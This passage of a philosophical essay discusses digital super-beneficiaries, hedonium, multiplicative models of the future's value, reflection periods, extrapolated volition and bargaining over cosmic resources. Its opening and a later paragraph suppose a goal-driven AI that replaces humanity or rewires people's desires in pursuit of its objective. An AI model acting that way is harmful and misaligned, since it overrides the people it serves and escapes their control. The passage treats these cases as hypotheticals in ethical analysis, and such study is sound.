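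The agent in the earlier example ruined humanity for a tiny gain because it gave human thriving no weight. A happiness maximiser gives every person's happiness full weight, but it may still replace us because the energy we use could produce more happiness elsewhere. Persuading it to care more about happiness would not help. People are safe from it only if they have power over it or if its goal includes something besides total happiness.

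Some hedonists would accept being replaced. They might say that if the new minds really were happier, our reluctance is no better than that of a king who refuses to give up his palace for a hospital. But the king would survive giving up his palace, whereas the machine might need the energy that keeps us alive.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom show that this problem also arises for people who aren't hedonists. They use "super-beneficiary" to mean a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it.

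They describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some depend only on how computers work. Software is quick to copy, and digital minds need no housing, food or medicine. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also run thousands of times faster than ours and experience thousands of years in one. Running faster takes more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to the speed, so it may not produce more life for the same energy. But it lets an existing mind gain far more from wealth than any human could, which matters to those who care mainly about existing individuals.

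Other ways depend on what makes a life go well. A designer could free a digital mind from boredom and tolerance, which limit human pleasures, or make its pleasures as intense as our worst pains. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, the designer could give it preferences that are trivial to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. An objective-list theorist could imagine minds with deeper friendships than ours and more ambitious projects that they never get too tired or distracted to finish.

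Strong preferences are harder to engineer. Multiplying all of an agent's scores by a thousand doesn't change its choices, so larger scores aren't evidence that it wants anything a thousand times as much as we do. Someone has to decide how to compare preferences across different minds. Giving every agent's preferences equal weight would solve this problem, but it would give a thermostat as much influence as a person.

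Even people who reject utilitarianism would face difficult choices if digital minds existed. Suppose a government divides a fund of 1,000 units equally among its citizens. A hundred humans would get 10 units each, but if 9,900 digital minds became citizens, each share would fall to 0.1. That might be plenty for a digital mind and far too little for a human. The digital minds would also have 99 per cent of the votes.

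We could avoid this by not creating super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. If so, we do nothing wrong by not creating super-beneficiaries, especially if they would harm people who already exist. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. A weaker version, which gives some extra weight to people who already exist, is easier to accept and still leaves some reason to create super-beneficiaries.

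### Sharing with them

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries.

| Policy | Humans' share | Super-beneficiaries' share | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to ordinary humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Very low | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Worst |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% of B | Perhaps over 90% of A |

People could do very well under C because the total would be so large. If digital minds made the economy a million times bigger, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times today's whole economy. Someone unsure whether A or B is right should find C very attractive, since little is lost whichever is right.

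But a pure happiness maximiser would still choose B, because it always prefers 100 per cent to 99.99. Humans would keep their share only if the rule was part of the machine's goal, or if someone could enforce it after the digital minds had become far more numerous and powerful than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that support the arrangement and build the same support into their successors.

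They also suggest limits on copying. Before copying itself, a mind might have to deposit enough money to support the copy, or get a permit, and it might have to share its vote with its copies. To check that such rules are fair, they ask whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely limit how often they used it. This test follows from two principles of non-discrimination. If two beings have the same functions and conscious experience, their moral status should not differ because one is made of silicon, or because one came from a factory.

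Designing minds to support our privileges is harder to justify by the same test. Parents teach their children to respect their elders, but most people would be uneasy about parents who edited an embryo's genes to make sure of it. The minds' agreement would also be weak evidence that the arrangement was fair, because we would have built them to agree. Protecting a human minority still seems much better than B, but we might wrong the digital minds in a way they could never notice.

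### Losing most of the value through one mistake

The hedonium case illustrates a more general worry. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that a future could be free of obvious disasters and still lose most of the value it could have had. In *No Easy Eutopia*, from the same series, he and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people with free choice, a healthy natural world and very little animal suffering. They think a single mistake could make even this future far worse than the best we could achieve.

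A mistake about wellbeing would be enough to waste nearly all of the future's potential value, because the main theories disagree so much about redesigned minds. Objective-list theorists could think that a future full of "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth, had wasted nearly everything, and hedonists could think the same of a future of friendship, art and discovery. People could make similar mistakes about how many people there should be, what rights digital minds should have, or who gets to own other star systems. Everyone living in such a future might still be content, because people could edit themselves or their children to like what they had.

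Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* models the value of the future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, fairness and the use of available resources, and that each is half right. The future then has

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

or about 3 per cent of the highest possible value. One bad factor can also cancel many good ones. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If each of five factors is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the average product is also about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand scores above about 0.48.

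MacAskill uses figures like these to compare improving the future with ensuring that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and would then achieve 10 per cent of its potential value. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 10, or 2 percentage points, to the expected value of the future. Perfecting the futures in which we survive would add 0.8 × 90, or 72 points. But he admits that improving those futures may be much harder than ensuring survival, which he considers the best argument against his view.

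### Whether we should multiply

Multiplying is right for some goods. On a total hedonist view, the value of the future is the amount of resources used times the happiness each unit produces, so halving either halves the total. Multiplying is much less obviously right for goods such as happiness and diversity. If a billion people lived happy and free lives but were all very similar, their score for diversity might be close to 0, and multiplying would then make their world hardly better than extinction. If we averaged the five factors instead, a future that got each one half right would keep half its value. Or perhaps each kind of mistake can remove at most half the value, so that getting a factor half right leaves 0.75 of it. The future would then keep 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent, of its value.

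The number of factors is also partly up to us. If we split happiness into joy and freedom from pain, the number of factors rises from five to six, and a half-right future falls from 3 per cent to 1.6 per cent even though nothing in it has changed.

The factors are probably not independent either. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about population and space. If all five factors always had the same value, and that value was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, their average product would be 1/6, or about 17 per cent, instead of the 3 per cent expected if they were independent. Someone who wanted to improve the future might therefore do better to work on something that affects all the factors, such as how a society makes decisions, than on any one of them.

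Multiplication can also give the wrong result if factors can be negative. A future full of misery and oppression might score −1 for happiness and −1 for freedom, and multiplying these gives +1. The model avoids this by not letting any factor fall below 0, so it can't represent futures that are worse than nothing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's second argument does not depend on counting factors. They define value by what we should hope for. If a future has 3 per cent of the value of the best one, a gamble with a 4 per cent chance of the best future and a 96 per cent chance of extinction is better than getting that future for certain. Hardly anyone would hope for this gamble over the common-sense utopia, and MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that their view is not intuitively obvious. But they argue that most plausible moral theories are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close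 to the best. For example, if twice as many happy lives are always twice as good, a perfect Earth surrounded by billions of empty galaxies has only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

This is a strong argument for people who already accept such a theory, but others may see the gamble as a reason to reject the theory. The multiplication makes the danger easy to picture but does little to show how great it is. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, after earlier estimates of less than 1 per cent and close to 10 per cent.

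### Aiming at several goods at once

If maximising happiness alone leads to hedonium, the designers could add wisdom, friendship and freedom to the machine's goal. The result depends heavily on how they combine them. Suppose the machine has 100 units of resources, and needs 1 to produce a unit of bliss and 2 to produce a unit of wisdom. If its goal is bliss plus wisdom, it will produce 100 units of bliss and no wisdom, because bliss takes fewer resources. If its goal is bliss times wisdom, it will use half its resources on each and produce 50 units of bliss and 25 of wisdom. So multiplying may be a good rule for a machine even if it is a doubtful theory of value, because it keeps the machine from abandoning anything on the list.

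This approach assumes that we can list everything that matters and measure each item. If we leave out privacy, nothing in the machine's goal will protect it. Each measure must also withstand the same pressure as the smile detector. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could break friendship down into loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, and reassemble these in the most efficient form. The result would be wonderful if those are the right ingredients, but if something is missing, the universe could fill with close imitations of friendship.

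### Waiting until we know more

People could also postpone the choice. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a world would probably have little risk of extinction, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. A long period of reflection before settling the stars is one version of this.

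Waiting works only if nobody uses the delay to seize the resources that others are still discussing, so it requires the kind of worldwide control that Bostrom wanted from a singleton. It also works only if reflection leads to good conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that it would lead everyone to the same ones. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. Present agreement about health and wealth may be like the first 10 metres, because both are useful whatever people ultimately want.

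Very clever AI advisers might correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which could remove many disagreements. But politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose machines the same way or ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare giving such advice to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Still, a delay is much easier to correct than a universe of hedonium, as long as the delay ends before some group makes its own unexamined values permanent.

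### Extrapolating what people want

People could ask the machine to work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then do that. Supporters call this coherent extrapolated volition. Anissimov and Mijic expect that it would at least make people kinder and healthier and free them from the hedonic treadmill. Mijic adds that he didn't know such good feelings were possible until his first kiss, and that humanity may be equally ignorant of what it is missing. If so, a machine that gave us only what we want now would miss some of the best possibilities.

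Muehlhauser and Helm also recommend theories based on ideal preferences. A machine designed to satisfy people's actual desires could rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. On an ideal-preference theory, their satisfaction afterwards would not justify the rewiring, just as Ruth's later approval did not justify her mood edits.

The proposal assumes there is a fact about what someone would want on reflection, but the answer may depend on which arguments she hears first, how much she trusts her initial feelings, and how far she is willing to let her values change. Somebody has to choose these conditions, and if the choice is a matter of taste, people will choose differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of brain produced them most efficiently. The machine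 would then have to combine their preferences or decide between them. It would also have to decide whose preferences to include, which could greatly affect animals and minds that don't exist yet.

### Dividing resources by bargain

People who can't agree on a goal may still be able to agree on how to divide up space. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and the utilitarians can easily spare one.

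Groups can also share the same resources. Suppose hedonists want bliss, another group wants wisdom, and they have 100 units of resources between them. If they split these equally, each gets 50 units' worth of what it values. If they can instead create minds that are 90 per cent as blissful as possible and 90 per cent as wise, each gets 90. But the minds that produce bliss most efficiently may be unable to think. If the best available mixture is only 5 per cent as good as each side's ideal, they should split the resources and get 50 each. Bargaining therefore works best when groups have limited or very different wants, and worst when each wants the whole universe for a slightly different purpose.

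Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture a great many of them unless an animal lover gives him a galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad things count for more than good ones. They are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented such threats. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most, and if only a few people hold power when the bargain takes place, the best views may have nobody to represent them.

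A bargain requires less agreement about what is good than the other alternatives do, and it is the only one that could satisfy hedonists without giving them everything. But it gives each side a share in proportion to its power, which Shulman and Bostrom warn comes dangerously close to "might makes right". A hen has nothing to offer in return for a better life, so her share depends on whether someone with resources to trade cares about hens.
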